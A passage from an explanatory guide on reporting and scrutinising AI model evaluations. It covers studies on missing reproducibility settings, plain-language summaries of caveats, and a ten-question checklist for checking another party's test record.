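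Two later NIST drafts cover related topics. One, described in ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), sets out a four-stage method for organisations that build their own tests, which is closer to what the soup developer is doing. The other, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is open for comment until 22 February 2027 and covers uplift, or how much a system improves people's ability to carry out a task.

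Published results usually include much less detail than this. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. It checked 50,461 combinations of model, test and measure for the settings needed to repeat the run, and 96.5% lacked at least one. For ordinary tests, the only settings required were the temperature and the maximum reply length. The developer's first record would have failed this check because she left the reply length at its default. A result that passes may still be impossible to repeat, because the check doesn't cover the seed or the hardware.

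Some of these settings may exist in the original publications, because the database takes many results from leaderboards and automatic converters, which can lose details. But for 180 pairs of model and test, both the model's developer and an outside party had reported results, and the developers' entries contained an average of 0% of the required settings, compared with 16.6% for the outside parties' entries.

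Outside checks are also rare. Of the pairs, 98.2% had results from only one party. Of the 181 groups of results that came from several organisations, 94 contained differences larger than the 5% threshold that Reuel and colleagues use. The threshold doesn't account for sampling error, so chance may explain some of these differences, but a reader with only one report couldn't have known about any of them.

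### Will anyone read the limits?

A busy manager may read only the claim. The policy staff interviewed for *Evaluation Cards* wanted clear takeaways because they have little time for technical details, and Reuel and colleagues note that few people have adopted earlier forms and checklists. The Box Commons, a little-known group, adds in its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) that test results increasingly reach insurers, regulators and other readers without technical training.

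This is a reason to shorten the part that everyone reads, but the details still have to be available. *Evaluation Cards* opens with a plain-language summary and lets specialists switch to a fuller view of the same data. For each test, the summary has three fixed entries: what it measures, the main caveat and the intended use. The developer can put the same three at the top of her second record:

The test measures whether the assistant admits that a document doesn't contain the answer. The main caveat is that the assistant failed on medicine leaflets, where a wrong answer could hurt someone. The intended use is limited to short household documents in English, with the 8-bit copy of the model.

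She chooses the main caveat by asking which omission would do the most damage. The untested 4-bit copy affects more of her users, but a wrong dose is worse than a wrong storage time. She can also shorten the full list of untested conditions by leaving out any that no sensible reader would assume she had covered, such as Latin poetry.

There is little evidence yet that summaries like this change decisions. People who tried *Evaluation Cards* in the interviews mostly liked it, but Reuel and colleagues still plan to study systematically how well it works for readers. The developer therefore also builds limits into the app that work even if nobody opens the record. She removes medicine leaflets from the app's list of document types and makes the program check the model file's hash when it starts.

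### Questions for someone else's record

1. Did the tester write the passing rule before reading the replies? If not, treat the pass rate as a description of those replies and ask for a new test.

2. How many calls did the tester send, and why are some missing from the count? "Ten passes" means little if there were thirty calls.

3. How many different cases are behind the result? Repeats of one recipe don't count as new documents.

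4. Would a useless model have passed? Look for cases in which the habitual answer is wrong, such as documents that do contain the answer.

5. Can someone else read the replies? Score a few passes and failures before looking at the verdicts. If the raw output is missing, nobody can separate the model's mistakes from the scorer's.

6. Is the tested file the one that users will run, with the same engine and settings? A matching model name isn't enough.

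7. Did the tester use any of these cases to improve the instruction? If so, ask for results on new ones.

8. Does the claim cover more than the result? Recalculate the lower bound, then cross out every domain, language, model and wording in the claim that has no calls behind it.

9. Are the remaining limits untested, inconclusive or failed? If the record contains only a general disclaimer, ask what the tester tried and what went wrong.

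10. What has changed since the date of the test? Check the file hash and the engine version on the machine that is running today.
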